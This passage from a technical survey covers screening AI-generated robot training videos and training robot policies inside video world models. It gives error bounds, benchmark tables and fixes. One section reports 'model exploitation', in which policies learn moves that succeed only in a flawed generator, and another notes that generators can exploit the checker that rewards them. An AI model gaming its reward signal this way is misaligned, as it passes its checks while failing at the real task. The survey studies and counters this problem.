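One video shows a furnished room and the other a bare simulator, so comparing their pixels would not show whether the motion matches. The team instead used V-JEPA 2, a network pre-trained on ordinary video, to convert 16 frames of each video into lists of numbers that represent their content. A small added network, called a probe, takes the lists for both videos and estimates p, the probability that the videos show the same motion. The team kept clips with p above 0.5.

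To train the probe without human labels, the researchers used real recordings, for which the true commands are known. Matched pairs consist of a recording and the replay of its own commands. Mismatched pairs take three forms:

- **Shifted in time.** The replay comes from the same recording but starts at least five frames earlier or later.
- **Swapped.** The replay comes from another recording of the same kind of skill, such as pouring.
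- **Shifted and swapped.** The replay comes from another recording and a different moment.

The matched pairs make up 80% of the training set. With y = 1 for a matched pair and 0 for a mismatched one, training minimises

loss = −y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

The researchers kept generated clips out of this training, because their labels might be wrong and would teach the probe false matches.

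On 500 held-out pairs, again 80% matched, the probe separated matched from mismatched pairs only moderately well. At the setting that accepted 75% of the matched pairs (300 of 400), it also accepted about 42 of the 100 mismatched pairs. Of the accepted pairs, 87.6% were truly matched, compared with 80% if it had accepted every pair. This precision fell to 84.2% when the recordings came from a different dataset of the same robot.

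The probe did better on a more practical task, which was to catch generated examples in which the video is accurate but the inferred actions are wrong. The researchers checked 400 generated examples by hand and found 27 of this kind. Their filter rejected 19 of them (70.4%), while a filter that used DreamGen Bench's physics prompt rejected one (3.7%) because it judges only the video. With 27 cases, the new filter's true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 84%, and the test didn't measure how many good clips it rejected.

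### What the filter did for policies

The main experiment used a simulated GR1 humanoid. The team pre-trained GR00T N1.5, a newer version of Nvidia's VLA, on about 3,000 real recordings and 10,000 generated clips, then fine-tuned it on 300 demonstrations for each of 24 tabletop tasks. They ran 50 attempts at each task.

| Screening of the generated clips | Average success |
|---|---|
| No generated clips used | 15.4% |
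| Unfiltered | 22.7% |
| DreamGen Bench's physics prompt | 22.8% |
| VideoCon-Physics | 23.0% |
| The team's own VLM filter alone | 24.2% |
| VLM filter, then ranking by similarity to the replay | 26.0% |
| VLM filter, then the probe | 29.3% |

Each figure covers 1,200 attempts, so a difference of less than about 3.5 points could be chance. The full method had a clear effect, but the plausibility filters had no measurable one. The probe's 3.3-point advantage over simple similarity ranking is borderline. Some of the gain also depended on the video network, since replacing V-JEPA 2 with a smaller one gave 25.4%.

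The policy trained on all the generated data, including the clips that the filter rejected, for the first 50,000 of 60,000 pre-training steps, and on only the filtered set for the last 10,000. The team suspects that label quality matters more once a policy has seen plenty of data. This fits the earlier evidence that a policy can still learn the overall plan of a movement from flawed clips.

The best threshold remains unknown. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.25 to 0.50, the strictest value reported, increased success from 25.2% to 26.6% to 29.3%. Raising it further must at some point leave too few clips for training.

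With 1,000 demonstrations per task instead of 300, filtering had almost no benefit. Success was 34.0% with unfiltered clips and 34.6% with filtered ones, compared with 27.9% without generated clips. Nearly all of the improvement from generated clips came from the six tasks that involve objects with moving parts, where unfiltered clips raised success from 19.0% to 43.0%. On the 18 rearrangement tasks, success rose only from 30.9% to 31.0%. Presumably 1,000 correct demonstrations were enough to override most of what the policy had learned from bad labels. Screening therefore seems to matter most when real data is scarce, which is also when people are most likely to use generated clips.

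A second benchmark, DexMimicGen, has six two-handed tasks, with 100 demonstrations used for each. Filtering raised average success over three training runs from 49.3% to 57.6%. Most of the gain was on the GR1 (59.3% to 72.2%). The gain was smaller on a pair of Panda arms (39.3% to 42.9%), which never appeared in the generated clips.

### Choosing the best of several clips

The probe can also choose among clips in best-of-N selection. The generator makes N clips from the same photograph and instruction, the VLM filter removes the implausible ones, and the probe picks the remaining clip with the highest p. If a fraction q of clips are good and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N is good is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, or 91% for q = 0.45 and N = 4. The chance of selecting a good clip is lower in practice, because the attempts aren't independent (a generator that fails on a scene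 once will often fail on it again) and the probe may not pick the good clip.

Best-of-N selection, which generates N clips per prompt and keeps the best one, has an advantage over plain filtering when there are few prompts. A filter can reject every clip of a difficult scene, which skews the remaining data towards easy scenes, whereas best-of-N keeps a clip for nearly every prompt but requires N times as much generation.

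*RoboCurate* used N = 4 to train policies for two real humanoids. Each robot had 44 or 48 real demonstrations of one task and none of the other tasks.

| Robot and task | Real data only | Plus one clip per prompt | Plus best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLEX: pick and place a can (demonstrated) | 25.0% | 37.5% | 47.9% |
| ALLEX: pick and place a cup (new object) | 16.7% | 33.3% | 43.8% |
| ALLEX: pour from a can (new behaviour) | 0.0% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
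| OpenArm: lifting task (demonstrated) | 37.5% | 43.8% | 46.9% |
| OpenArm: lift a box (new object) | 6.3% | 9.4% | 15.6% |

The improvement is consistent across all five tasks, but there were few attempts. On OpenArm, best-of-four selection led to 20 successes in 64 attempts, compared with 17 for unselected clips, a difference that could easily be chance. On ALLEX, where partial success earned half a point, best-of-four selection scored 28 points from 72 attempts, compared with 20 for unselected clips. The unselected clips had also skipped the VLM filter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the probe's effect.

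### What the motion comparison misses

Because the replay has no objects in it, the comparison can't detect friction, slipping or what happens to the object. In the earlier example, the generator draws the fingers closing 2 cm behind a pen, and the pen rises anyway. If the IDM correctly infers where the hand was, the replay shows the same reach, closing and lift, so the filter keeps the clip.

The probe may also miss small errors in the labels. Its video network shrinks each frame to 256 by 256 pixels. If the original image was 640 pixels wide, the 2 cm error in the pen example would change the gripper's width in the smaller frame by only about one pixel. Sixteen frames from a ten-second clip are more than half a second apart, too far apart to show that the fingers closed two frames late. The mismatches the probe trained on were also much larger than these, such as replays of entirely different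 recordings.

Agreement between video and actions is still a useful clue to whether a movement works. *EVO-WAM* (2026) screened rollouts from a policy that generates video and actions together, and compared the verdicts with replays in a simulator that did include the objects. A VLM accepted 197 of 700 rollouts, and 134 of those (68%) succeeded when replayed. Of the 197, 107 also passed an IDM-based check of whether the video and actions agreed. Replay succeeded for 92 of these (86.0%), compared with 42 of the 90 that failed the check (46.7%). The check removed most of the remaining bad rollouts, but it also rejected nearly a third of the good ones. In one rollout that failed on replay, the video shows a blue stapler reaching a scale, but in the replay the stapler never leaves the table.

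### Replaying the whole task

Replaying actions in a simulator shows what happens to the object only if the simulator includes that object, as in Grounded-Dreamer's replay check. The team then uses a rule such as "the cup is on the plate and the gripper is open" to check whether the replayed actions completed the task, and discards clips that fail.

The simulation check rejects some good clips. *R2S-Eval* (2026) found that slight errors in an object's estimated position can change the moment of contact and make a movement that succeeded on a real robot fail in simulation. It therefore allows up to eight attempts, moving the object by up to 1 cm and turning it to a random angle before each retry. This is reasonable for recordings of movements that succeeded, but it is risky for generated clips, because if the fingers close 1 cm beyond a pen, a retry can move the pen to where the fingers are.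 Even a movement with only a 10% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time. Running all eight attempts and requiring most to succeed would avoid this problem and also favour clips with a firm grasp.

Labelling errors cause false rejections too. When *RoboWM-Bench* replayed actions inferred from real successful videos, the few failures mainly involved shallow grasps, where a small error in the actions was enough to make the robot lose the object. Pre-training the inverse dynamics model on large amounts of simulated data reduced these failures substantially.

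Simulator errors can also make a robot succeed when it should fail. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) audits simulated benchmarks for contact artifacts, which are moments when the simulator handles contact wrongly. The audit replays an episode exactly, then reruns the same actions with the simulation changed from 0.1 seconds before the first artifact, and checks whether the task still succeeds. Exact replay requires more than the logged actions. In RoboTwin, for example, the success check reads the commanded gripper opening, so the audit has to restore that value at every step. Success rules can also be faulty. Gao and colleagues cite a system that generated simulated tasks automatically, in which 6 of 155 tasks had faulty steps or reward rules.

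Replaying actions on the physical robot avoids the simulator but takes as much robot time as a real attempt. Wang and colleagues used this method to test IDMs for VeriTouch. They inferred actions from 50 real recordings of five contact tasks, arranged each scene to match the recording's first image, and executed the actions. Actions from DreamGen's IDM succeeded 74% of the time, those from EVA's 84%, and those from their own 94%. Since the videos were real, most of the failures must have come from errors in the inferred actions. With DreamGen's IDM, about a quarter of clips of such tasks would therefore fail replay even if the video generator were perfect.

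### Checking touch

VeriTouch's generator predicts how the soft surfaces of two fingertip sensors deform, along with the video, and its verifier adds three checks on the predicted touch:

- **Timing.** A small VLM decides for each wrist-camera frame whether the fingers are touching the object. The periods of contact have to line up with those in the touch signal.
- **Realism.** A network pre-trained on touch data fills in hidden parts of the signal. A large error means the signal is unlike real sensor readings.
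- **Force.** Software estimates the force, and a VLM judges whether it suits the task. Picking up an egg calls for much less than wiping a whiteboard.

Wang and colleagues tested these checks on a policy that uses cameras and touch. Its average success on five real tasks was 33.3% after training with unfiltered clips, 43.3% with visual checks only, and 51.7% with visual and touch checks. Each average covers 150 attempts, so the total gain is well beyond chance, but the 8.4 points from the touch checks might not be. Those points came mostly from whiteboard wiping, where success rose from 23.3% to 45.0%, and from pulling back a toy car, where it rose from 60.0% to 73.3%. Success at picking up chips didn't improve.

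The touch checks accepted 93% of 460 genuine recordings, but also about 35% of 460 copies whose touch signal the team had corrupted. They may miss errors in generated clips too, because the touch signal in those clips is itself a prediction. If the generator shows a pen sticking to fingers that missed it, it may also predict matching pressure, and the timing check would then not detect the error.

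Adding more clips kept helping when they had passed all these checks. In a separate experiment with longer training, the same policy scored 33.0% with real demonstrations alone and 67.0% with four verified clips for every real demonstration. The robot reached the object almost every time in both cases (94% and 100%), but the rate of proper contact after reaching it rose from 54.7% to 80.0%.

### Human review

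People can help determine what a generated clip shows. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) generates clips of robot failures for training failure detectors. It inserts the motion from a recorded failure into a recording of a success, and a video world model generates what would follow. AI agents label the events in each clip, and human reviewers verify the labels. This screening removed 9.8% of the clips for an industrial task and 11.2% of those for a set of household-style tasks.

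These rejection rates are much lower than the 55% of Grounded-Dreamer attempts that failed during generation, but the two figures measure different things. FailureGen's motion comes from real robots, so labeling it doesn't require an IDM. Its reviewers check only that the scene is coherent and the event is clear, so a clip in which the robot unexpectedly keeps hold of the object is still usable with a different label. When the team needed actual failures, 75 of 108 candidates qualified, including 6 that showed a different failure from the intended one.

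Adding the 75 clips to real training data raised the number of failures a detector caught from 28 to 33 out of 36. A detector can learn a lot from a clip in which a reel falls at slightly the wrong speed, but a policy that has to pick up the reel needs accurate finger positions, and a reviewer can't measure those to within a few millimetres by watching a video.

### Correcting the generator

Discarding clips wastes the computing time that went into them, and a generator that makes the same mistake every time will keep making it. EVA uses the speed and acceleration check to retrain the generator. The reward for each clip is

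R = −(λⱼ · Pⱼ + λα · Pα + λᵥ · Pᵥ + λₐ · Pₐ)

Here Pⱼ and Pα penalise jerk and acceleration, Pᵥ and Pₐ penalise exceeding the robot's speed and acceleration limits, and the λ values are weights. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of clips and a frozen IDM infers their actions. The algorithm then makes clips whose reward is above the group's average more likely. Another term in the objective penalises large departures from the generator's original behaviour.

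In the EVA study, Wang and colleagues had people rate clips generated from 210 prompts before and after this training. The share with a plausible arm rose from 70.5% to 91.4%, but the share with plausible contact and object motion rose only from 83.3% to 86.2%. The smaller gain is to be expected, because the reward includes nothing about contact, friction or force. When a simulated robot executed the inferred actions, average success over 21 tasks rose from 45.8% to 52.3%.

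The team also compared retraining the generator with selecting among its clips. Generating four clips and choosing the one with the highest reward raised success on three tasks from 53.0% to 63.3%, and the retrained generator reached 65.0% with a single clip. Selection requires four clips for each one kept, while retraining happens only once, so retraining should take less compute for a large dataset. For a few hundred clips, selection is simpler.

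A generator trained to satisfy one inverse dynamics model (IDM) could learn to exploit that model's errors. However, success still rose by 6.2 points when the clips' movements were executed using a second IDM, which had a different design and had played no part in the reward. Any team that retrains its generator this way should keep a separate check for screening, because the clips will pass the original one more easily whether or not they are better.

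Retraining the generator on its own accepted clips is less promising. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) points out that these clips add no new evidence about the world, so only clips of actions executed by a robot or simulator can fill gaps in the generator's training data.

### Uncertainty estimates

Clips can also be screened using the generator's own uncertainty estimates. *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) divides a generator's uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the situation itself, as when the instruction "move the cup" doesn't specify a destination. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little training data, and it is the only part that is a reason to distrust a clip.

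One standard way to separate them uses several models trained slightly differently. If model m predicts a cup's final height with mean μₘ and variance σₘ², then

total variance = average of σₘ² + variance of μₘ

The first term is the randomness that every model predicts, and the second is the disagreement between models. Large disagreement suggests that the training data wasn't enough to determine the prediction.

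A single score for a whole clip doesn't show which part is doubtful, such as the half-second in which the fingers close. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) therefore trains a generator to estimate its confidence in each small patch of each frame. The estimates were well calibrated on two datasets of robot recordings, meaning parts of the video given 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. In experiments with a real WidowX arm, the estimates also flagged unfamiliar scenes and actions.

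Teams could use such estimates to cut a clip short instead of discarding it. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) stops each predicted sequence once uncertainty passes a threshold and trains a world model only on the part before that point. *SC3-Eval* (2026) also stops unreliable sequences when testing a policy, so that later errors don't distort its score. Cutting clips this way might keep the reach and drop a doubtful grasp, but the training data would then contain many reaches and few grasps.

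Screening by uncertainty can miss false clips because a generator can be confidently wrong. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* warns that generative models can be confident far from their training data. Success bias is likely to cause such errors. If five generators have all learned from recordings in which a closed gripper always lifts the cup, all five will predict a lifted cup even when the gripper narrowly misses it. Because they agree, the estimated epistemic uncertainty is low and the false clip passes. It is still an open question whether screening by uncertainty improves a policy trained on the remaining clips.

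### A budget for 1,000 clips

Suppose a team generates 1,000 clips and wants to know how many will be left. The calculation below counts a clip as good if its pseudo-actions would complete the task in a simulator, and it makes these assumptions:

- 45% of the clips are good, as in Grounded-Dreamer.
- The VLM passes 82% of good clips and 33% of bad ones. These are the rates of VeriTouch's fine-tuned judge on single criteria, applied here to whole clips.
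- The check that video and actions agree passes 69% of good clips and 24% of bad ones, as in *EVO-WAM*.
- Human reviewers remove another 10%, as in FailureGen.
- The checks make their mistakes independently of one another.

| After this step | Clips left | Good clips among them | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 1,000 | 450 | 45% |
| VLM judge | 549 | 370 | 67% |
| Check that video and actions agree | 297 | 254 | 86% |
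| Replay for task success | 254 | 254 | 100% |
| Human review | 229 | 229 | 100% |

The figure is 100% only because a good clip is defined here as one that replays successfully. Speed and acceleration limits are omitted because their rejection rate depends heavily on the generator, but they take so little compute that they are worth applying anyway.

At DreamGen's rate of 20 GPU-minutes per clip, generation takes 333 GPU-hours, or about 1.5 for each clip that passes screening. A generator 50 times faster would take under 7 GPU-hours, and human review would then be the larger expense. Reviewing the 254 clips that reach that stage takes about eight and a half hours at two minutes each.

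The VLM and agreement checks remove 196 good clips along with bad ones. A team that already has a simulated copy of the scene should instead replay all 1,000 clips in it. At one minute each, this takes about 17 hours on one machine and finds all 450 good clips, of which about 405 remain after review. Without a simulated copy, the two checks are worth using. The VLM check alone leaves a set in which a third of the clips are bad, more than the 20% that probably lowered success in Grounded-Dreamer's contamination test. Adding the agreement check lowers that share to 14%.

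These results depend heavily on the quality of the generator. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), only 553 of 3,000 imagined rollouts (18%) from the better of two generators passed filters for task progress and consistency with the robot's actions. If only 18% of the 1,000 clips were good, the VLM and the agreement check together would leave about 167 clips, and 38% of them would still be bad. Before choosing its checks, a team should replay a random sample of its clips, in a simulator or on the robot, to estimate the share that are good before screening. A sample of 100 gives that share to within about 10 percentage points.

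## Training inside an interactive world generator

A team can screen a fixed set of clips once. When a policy trains by reinforcement learning inside an action-conditioned model, the model generates new footage after every update, and that footage depends on what the policy has learned so far, so one screening isn't enough.

### One round of practice

An attempt starts from a real photograph of the scene. The policy takes the photograph and the instruction and outputs a chunk of actions. The generator predicts the frames that would follow, and the last frame becomes the policy's next camera image. This repeats until the attempt ends, and a reward model then classifies whether the video shows the finished task. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used chunks of 24 actions, so most of its simulated tasks took about ten passes through the generator.

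Many recent systems turn these verdicts into an update with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy makes several attempts from the same photograph, and each attempt m receives a verdict yₘ of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Its advantage is

Aₘ = (yₘ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's verdicts. If two of eight attempts succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely, with a limit on how far one update can shift the policy. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

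Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReCal-VLA* that an error shared by a whole group of attempts cancels out, but an error that changes which attempts look better does not. Suppose two of eight attempts grip the pen, two close 2 cm behind it, and four miss widely. If the generator shows the pen rising in both the grips and the near misses, those four attempts get +1 and the other four get −1, so the policy learns to miss by 2 cm as strongly as it learns to grip. If the generator showed all eight succeeding, the policy would learn nothing. In this setting, a generator that wrongly shows success in some failed attempts can therefore do more harm than one that shows success in every attempt.

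Unlike learning from fixed clips, this arrangement needs no inverse dynamics model (IDM) to infer the commands, because the policy chose them itself. This leaves only the images and the verdict as sources of error. Failed attempts also become useful, because the update needs both successes and failures. However, as Wu and colleagues note, the generated footage depends on the current policy, and errors compound along the paths the policy chooses. Rewarding a false success leads to more attempts like it, whereas the number of false clips in a fixed dataset doesn't grow.

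### Feeding in the actions

The simplest way to give a generator the robot's commands is to pass them in as numbers. World-VLA-Loop converts each hand pose into a vector and adds it to the signal that carries the current noise level. The network then has to learn where the arm should appear in the image for each vector.

*GeniWorld* (Gu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calculates this with geometry instead. Software reads the robot's description file, which lists its links and joints, works out the pose that each command produces, and renders the arm alone from the camera's viewpoint. The generator receives this picture along with the scene. The team trained several versions on 2,250 simulated recordings from RoboTwin and had each one predict recordings that were not in its training data. The table gives the average perceptual difference from the true frames (LPIPS, where lower is better).

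| Form of the action input | Scenes like those in training | New objects, layouts and backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.377 | 0.366 |
| Numbers, in Ctrl-World | 0.165 | 0.285 |
| Hand's path drawn in the image | 0.185 | 0.300 |
| Skeleton of the arm | 0.180 | 0.257 |
| Fully rendered arm | 0.055 | 0.144 |

Ctrl-World did much better than the team's own version with numbers, so part of the gap comes from how a model uses the numbers. The rendered arm still had the lowest error by a wide margin. With the rendered arm, cutting the generator's noise-removal steps from 50 to 5 made it about ten times faster and worsened a standard measure of video quality by only about 2%, compared with about 22% for the version with numbers.

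Rendering requires an accurate model of the robot and a calibrated camera, and it determines only where the arm goes. The generator still has to predict what the object does.

### Scoring an attempt

The reward model's only input is generated frames or the generator's internal representation of them. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a small image classifier that outputs success or failure with a vision-language model that gives graded scores. The classifier worked about as well and ran much faster.

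World-VLA-Loop builds the judge into the generator as a small network that predicts success from the generator's internal representation. On two simulated tasks and one real-world task, its predictions were correct 88%, 90% and 94% of the time, compared with 84%, 58% and 84% for Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model. Training the judge and generator together also improved the video. The share of clips that showed the correct outcome was 92%, 90% and 90% with the built-in judge, compared with 68%, 70% and 80% without it.

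*Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) describes a graded reward that needs no trained judge. It measures the distance between a network's representations of the current image and a goal image, so a policy gets credit for partial progress.

None of these designs can correct errors in the generated video. If the generator shows the pen rising between fingers that missed it, even an accurate judge will report a success.

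### Actions that succeed only in the generator

Reinforcement learning keeps any behavior that earns a reward, including movements that work only because the generator predicts their results wrongly. This problem is called model exploitation. Chang and colleagues measured it by training a VLA entirely inside a generator on ten LIBERO tasks. The policy's success rate as judged inside the generator rose to about 85%, while its true rate in the simulator stalled at 68.8%. They report 77.6% for the same setting after all 300 updates, so the gap may have narrowed later in training.

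In World-VLA-Loop, a physical robot had to push a cube into a dustpan. After one round of training inside the generator, it tended to move its hand in front of the cube, because the generator had not learned to predict the result of that movement accurately.

Training in a generator can raise a policy's success rate there while lowering it on the robot. Suppose a policy has two ways to reach for the pen. A careful reach succeeds 60% of the time, both on the robot and in the generator. A reach that stops short never works on the robot but works 90% of the time in the generator. If the policy initially stops short in 5% of attempts, its success rate is 61.5% in the generator and 57% on the robot. Training favours the movement that succeeds more often in the generator. If the policy ends up stopping short every time, its success rate is 90% in the generator and 0% on the robot.

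A rising score inside the generator is therefore weak evidence of progress, so a team has to check some of the training on the robot or in a physics simulator.

### How errors grow with the length of a rollout

The standard bound on the damage comes from Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*. Let η be the total reward a policy really earns and η̂ the total it earns inside the model. Then

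η ≥ η̂ − [ 2γ · rₘₐₓ · (εₘ + 2δ) / (1 − γ)² + 4 · rₘₐₓ · δ / (1 − γ) ]

Here rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward per step. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. The model error εₘ is the total variation distance between the predicted and true next states, which is about the chance that they differ when matched as closely as possible. Janner and colleagues measure it on states visited by the policy that collected the training data. δ is how far the current policy has moved from that data-collecting policy.

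The square comes from errors that persist. Once a prediction goes wrong, every later step starts from a wrong state. By step t, the chance that this has happened is at most t · εₘ, and adding up the discounted reward at risk gives

2 · rₘₐₓ · εₘ · (γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …) = 2γ · rₘₐₓ · εₘ / (1 − γ)²

The next table applies the full bound with a maximum reward of 1 per step.

| Model error εₘ | Policy change δ | Possible loss over about 20 steps (γ = 0.95) | Possible loss over about 100 steps (γ = 0.99) |
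|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.8 of 20 | 19.8 of 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4 of 20 | 59.8 of 100 |
| 1% | 0 | 7.6 of 20 | More than 100, so no guarantee |

With an error of 0.1%, making the horizon five times as long raises the possible loss 26-fold. Even a small policy change also hurts, because the model has no training data for the states the new policy reaches.

Janner and colleagues call their analysis overly pessimistic, and the number it gives is hard to apply to video because a generated frame always differs from the real one in some pixels. Only errors that affect the outcome matter, such as getting wrong whether the fingers hold the cup. A simpler estimate works for a task judged only once, at the end. If each pass through the generator has an independent 5% chance of such an error, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, over ten passes and about 54% over fifteen.

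Those are realistic lengths. In World-VLA-Loop, tasks in three LIBERO groups took about ten passes. Tasks in the longest group took about fifteen, and by then the video was too blurry for training. WoVR reports that WMPO, an earlier method that trained entirely inside a generator, raised average success on the other three groups but left the longest at 13.8%.

### Shorter rollouts and better starting points

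The obvious response is to imagine less at a time. In a branched rollout, the model starts from a state that a real attempt reached and runs for only k steps. Janner and colleagues give a second bound for this case. After combining two of its terms, the possible loss is

2 · rₘₐₓ · [ γᵏ · δ / (1 − γ)² + k · ε′ / (1 − γ) ]

where ε′ is the model error on states that the current policy visits. The first term shrinks as k grows, because the starting states came from an outdated policy and a longer rollout relies on them less. The second grows with every imagined step. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.2% and ε′ = 0.1%, the possible loss is 40 for k = 0, about 34 for k = 70 and about 45 for k = 200. Comparing k = 0 with k = 1 shows that the first imagined step helps only if ε′ is smaller than δ.

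Even shorter rollouts worked better in their experiments. On a simulated hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, and keeping them at 1 step gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. With short rollouts, rewards inside the model closely tracked real ones, so the policy was not exploiting the model. These models predicted a few physical quantities such as joint positions, so the best lengths won't carry over to video.

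Rollouts can also be too short. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that in the extreme case the policy maximizes only the immediate reward. Short rollouts cause the same problem for a robot that earns its reward at the end of a task, because a short rollout from the first photograph ends before the hand reaches the pen.

WoVR deals with this by starting some rollouts from frames near a decisive moment, especially one where the current policy tends to fail. The generator then has to predict the grasp and lift but not the long approach before them. WoVR also always gives the generator the first frame of the attempt along with the most recent ones, which keeps the room and the objects from drifting. During training, it adds mild noise to the recent frames so that the generator can handle errors in its own output. The generator's error still roughly doubled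 between 128 and 512 frames, from an LPIPS of 0.047 to 0.091.

Another option is to make doubtful predictions less rewarding. Methods such as MOPO subtract a penalty from the predicted reward r̂,

r = r̂ − c · u

where u is an estimate of the model's uncertainty and c sets the strength of the penalty. If the judge awards 1 for a lift with an uncertainty of 0.8 and c is 1, the policy receives only 0.2. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) instead ends each rollout when the model stops being reliable. Like screening by uncertainty, both approaches can miss confident errors such as those from success bias. Running several large video generators to measure disagreement also multiplies the computing cost.

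### Mixing in real attempts

Real attempts give the policy verdicts that it can't exploit. ReCal-VLA calculates how many it needs and how far to trust the imagined ones. After each stage of training, it replays the commands from recorded real attempts through the generator, which takes no extra robot time. Each replayed attempt then has two advantages, a from the generator's verdict and b from the true one. The method multiplies the advantages of imagined attempts by

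w = Σab / Σa²

In the pen example, the two real grasps have b = 1.73 and the six misses have b = −0.58, while the generator gives +1 to four attempts and −1 to the other four. The weight is therefore 0.58. When the weight is below 0.5, using the generator's advantages at full strength gives a larger error than ignoring them. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the weight stayed below 0.5 throughout training. A similar ratio, Σab / Σb², measures how much of the true signal the generator reproduces, and the method collects more real attempts when this ratio is low.

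Chang and colleagues tested this on a two-armed robot folding a T-shirt.

| Source of practice attempts | Robot attempts used | Success in 50 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0 | 58% |
| Generator only | 0 | 68% |
| Half robot, half generator | 80 | 84% |
| ReCal-VLA | 44 | 84% |
| Robot only | 160 | 86% |

The differences among the last three rows could easily be due to chance, and each row comes from a single training run. The useful result is that training took less robot time. At a similar number of robot attempts, training on the robot alone had reached only 66%.

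Most of the benefit seems to come simply from including real attempts. In a simulated test on ten tasks, training only in the generator reached 75.2%. Adding real attempts raised this to 80.6%, weighting the imagined ones raised it to 81.4%, and directing the real attempts towards tasks with mixed outcomes raised it to 85.0%.

### Retraining the generator on the policy's own attempts

As the policy improves, its mistakes differ from those in the generator's training data, so δ in the bound above grows. World-VLA-Loop therefore trains the policy inside the generator, runs the improved policy on the robot, fine-tunes the generator on those runs, and repeats.

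The data includes near-successes, attempts that almost work but fail because the hand is slightly out of place. The team used about 50 successes and 50 failures per task. Without the near-successes, the share of clips showing the correct outcome fell from about 90% to 54–66%.

The table shows the result for two tasks on a real Franka arm, with 30 attempts per entry.

| Task | Starting policy | After one round | After two rounds |
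|---|---|---|---|
| Place a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

The second round restarted from the original policy, so its gain didn't come from training for longer. Each round added only four successes in 30 attempts, which could be chance, but the total gain over two rounds is probably real. Training took 25 to 35 hours per task, and adapting the generator took about 4 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

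WoVR retrains its generator only once. For each group of LIBERO tasks, it used 1,500 attempts by the starting policy to train the generator, then 1,000 by the improved policy to refine it. The average success rate rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. ReCal-VLA reached 68.8% from the same starting policy but used about 21,800 simulator attempts per group during training. The two studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a modest number of well-timed attempts can be enough.

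On real robots, WoVR raised average success from 51.1% to 80.0% on a Franka arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on an AgileX Piper, with 90 attempts behind each figure. WMPO reached 64.5% on the Franka and 18.9% on the Piper. The Piper is a noisier robot, and WoVR improved towel folding on it only from 3 successes in 30 attempts to 6.

### Teaching the generator what other actions do

More data of the usual kind may not fix a generator that makes too little use of the action. In *A Case of Mistaken Identity*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found a specific form of this error in Prophet, a generator made for training VLAs. From one simulated state, they gave it the recorded command and four alternatives: hold still, reverse the gripper, flip the direction of the movement, or halve it. They then checked which command's simulator result most resembled the change in each generated video. Prophet moved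 the arm by about the right amount, but its videos matched their own command only 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its ranking of candidate actions was almost unrelated to the true outcomes (a rank correlation of 0.06).

This error persists because of how ordinary training adds noise. When the network receives a real video with only a little noise, the outcome is still visible, so the network can predict the clean frames without using the action. In use, the generator starts from pure noise, which doesn't show the outcome.

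The proposed fix, OPIE, trains the generator on its own half-finished videos. For each of 781 situations, the generator starts all five videos from the same random noise, so any difference between them comes from the command, and training pushes those differences towards the simulator's. Training changes only a low-rank adapter where the commands enter the network, about 0.06% of the parameters, and takes about 1.8 GPU-hours. The adapter is active only during the early noise-removal steps, which determine what happens in the video, because keeping it on during the later steps, which mostly determine appearance, blurred the video.

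After the repair, 71% of the videos matched their own command and the rank correlation rose to 0.36. The team then trained policies in the original and the repaired generator and tested both on a real robot in four scenes, with 50 attempts per policy in each scene. Both policies faced the same object positions, and the operator didn't know which one was running. The success rate was 46.0% with the original generator and 76.5% with the repaired one, a gain of 30.5 points, give or take about 9. The gain ranged from 16 points in a scene with a pot and a stove to 48 in a two-step task with a cup and a banana. The adapter had learned only from simulated alternatives, so what it learned about the effects of different actions appears to transfer to real scenes.

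*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to Grounded-Dreamer) corrects the generator by comparing whole sequences with recordings. The generator predicts four consecutive chunks of video from a recorded opening image and the recorded commands. V-JEPA 2 converts the generated and recorded video into features, and a critic network learns to score recorded sequences higher than generated ones. The generator is then trained to raise the scores of its sequences. Judging several chunks together matters because the fingers often hide the moment of contact, and only the lift shows whether the grasp held.

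The team also added the policy's failed attempts to the training data. In a simulated test, the chance that the generator's results ranked a successful action sequence above a failed one (AUROC) rose from 0.712 to 0.849. Adding the failed attempts and training on the generator's own output produced more than half of that gain, reaching 0.791 without the critic. The critic accounted for most of the drop in the error of predicted object positions, from 9.0 to 5.5 pixels in a 256-pixel image.

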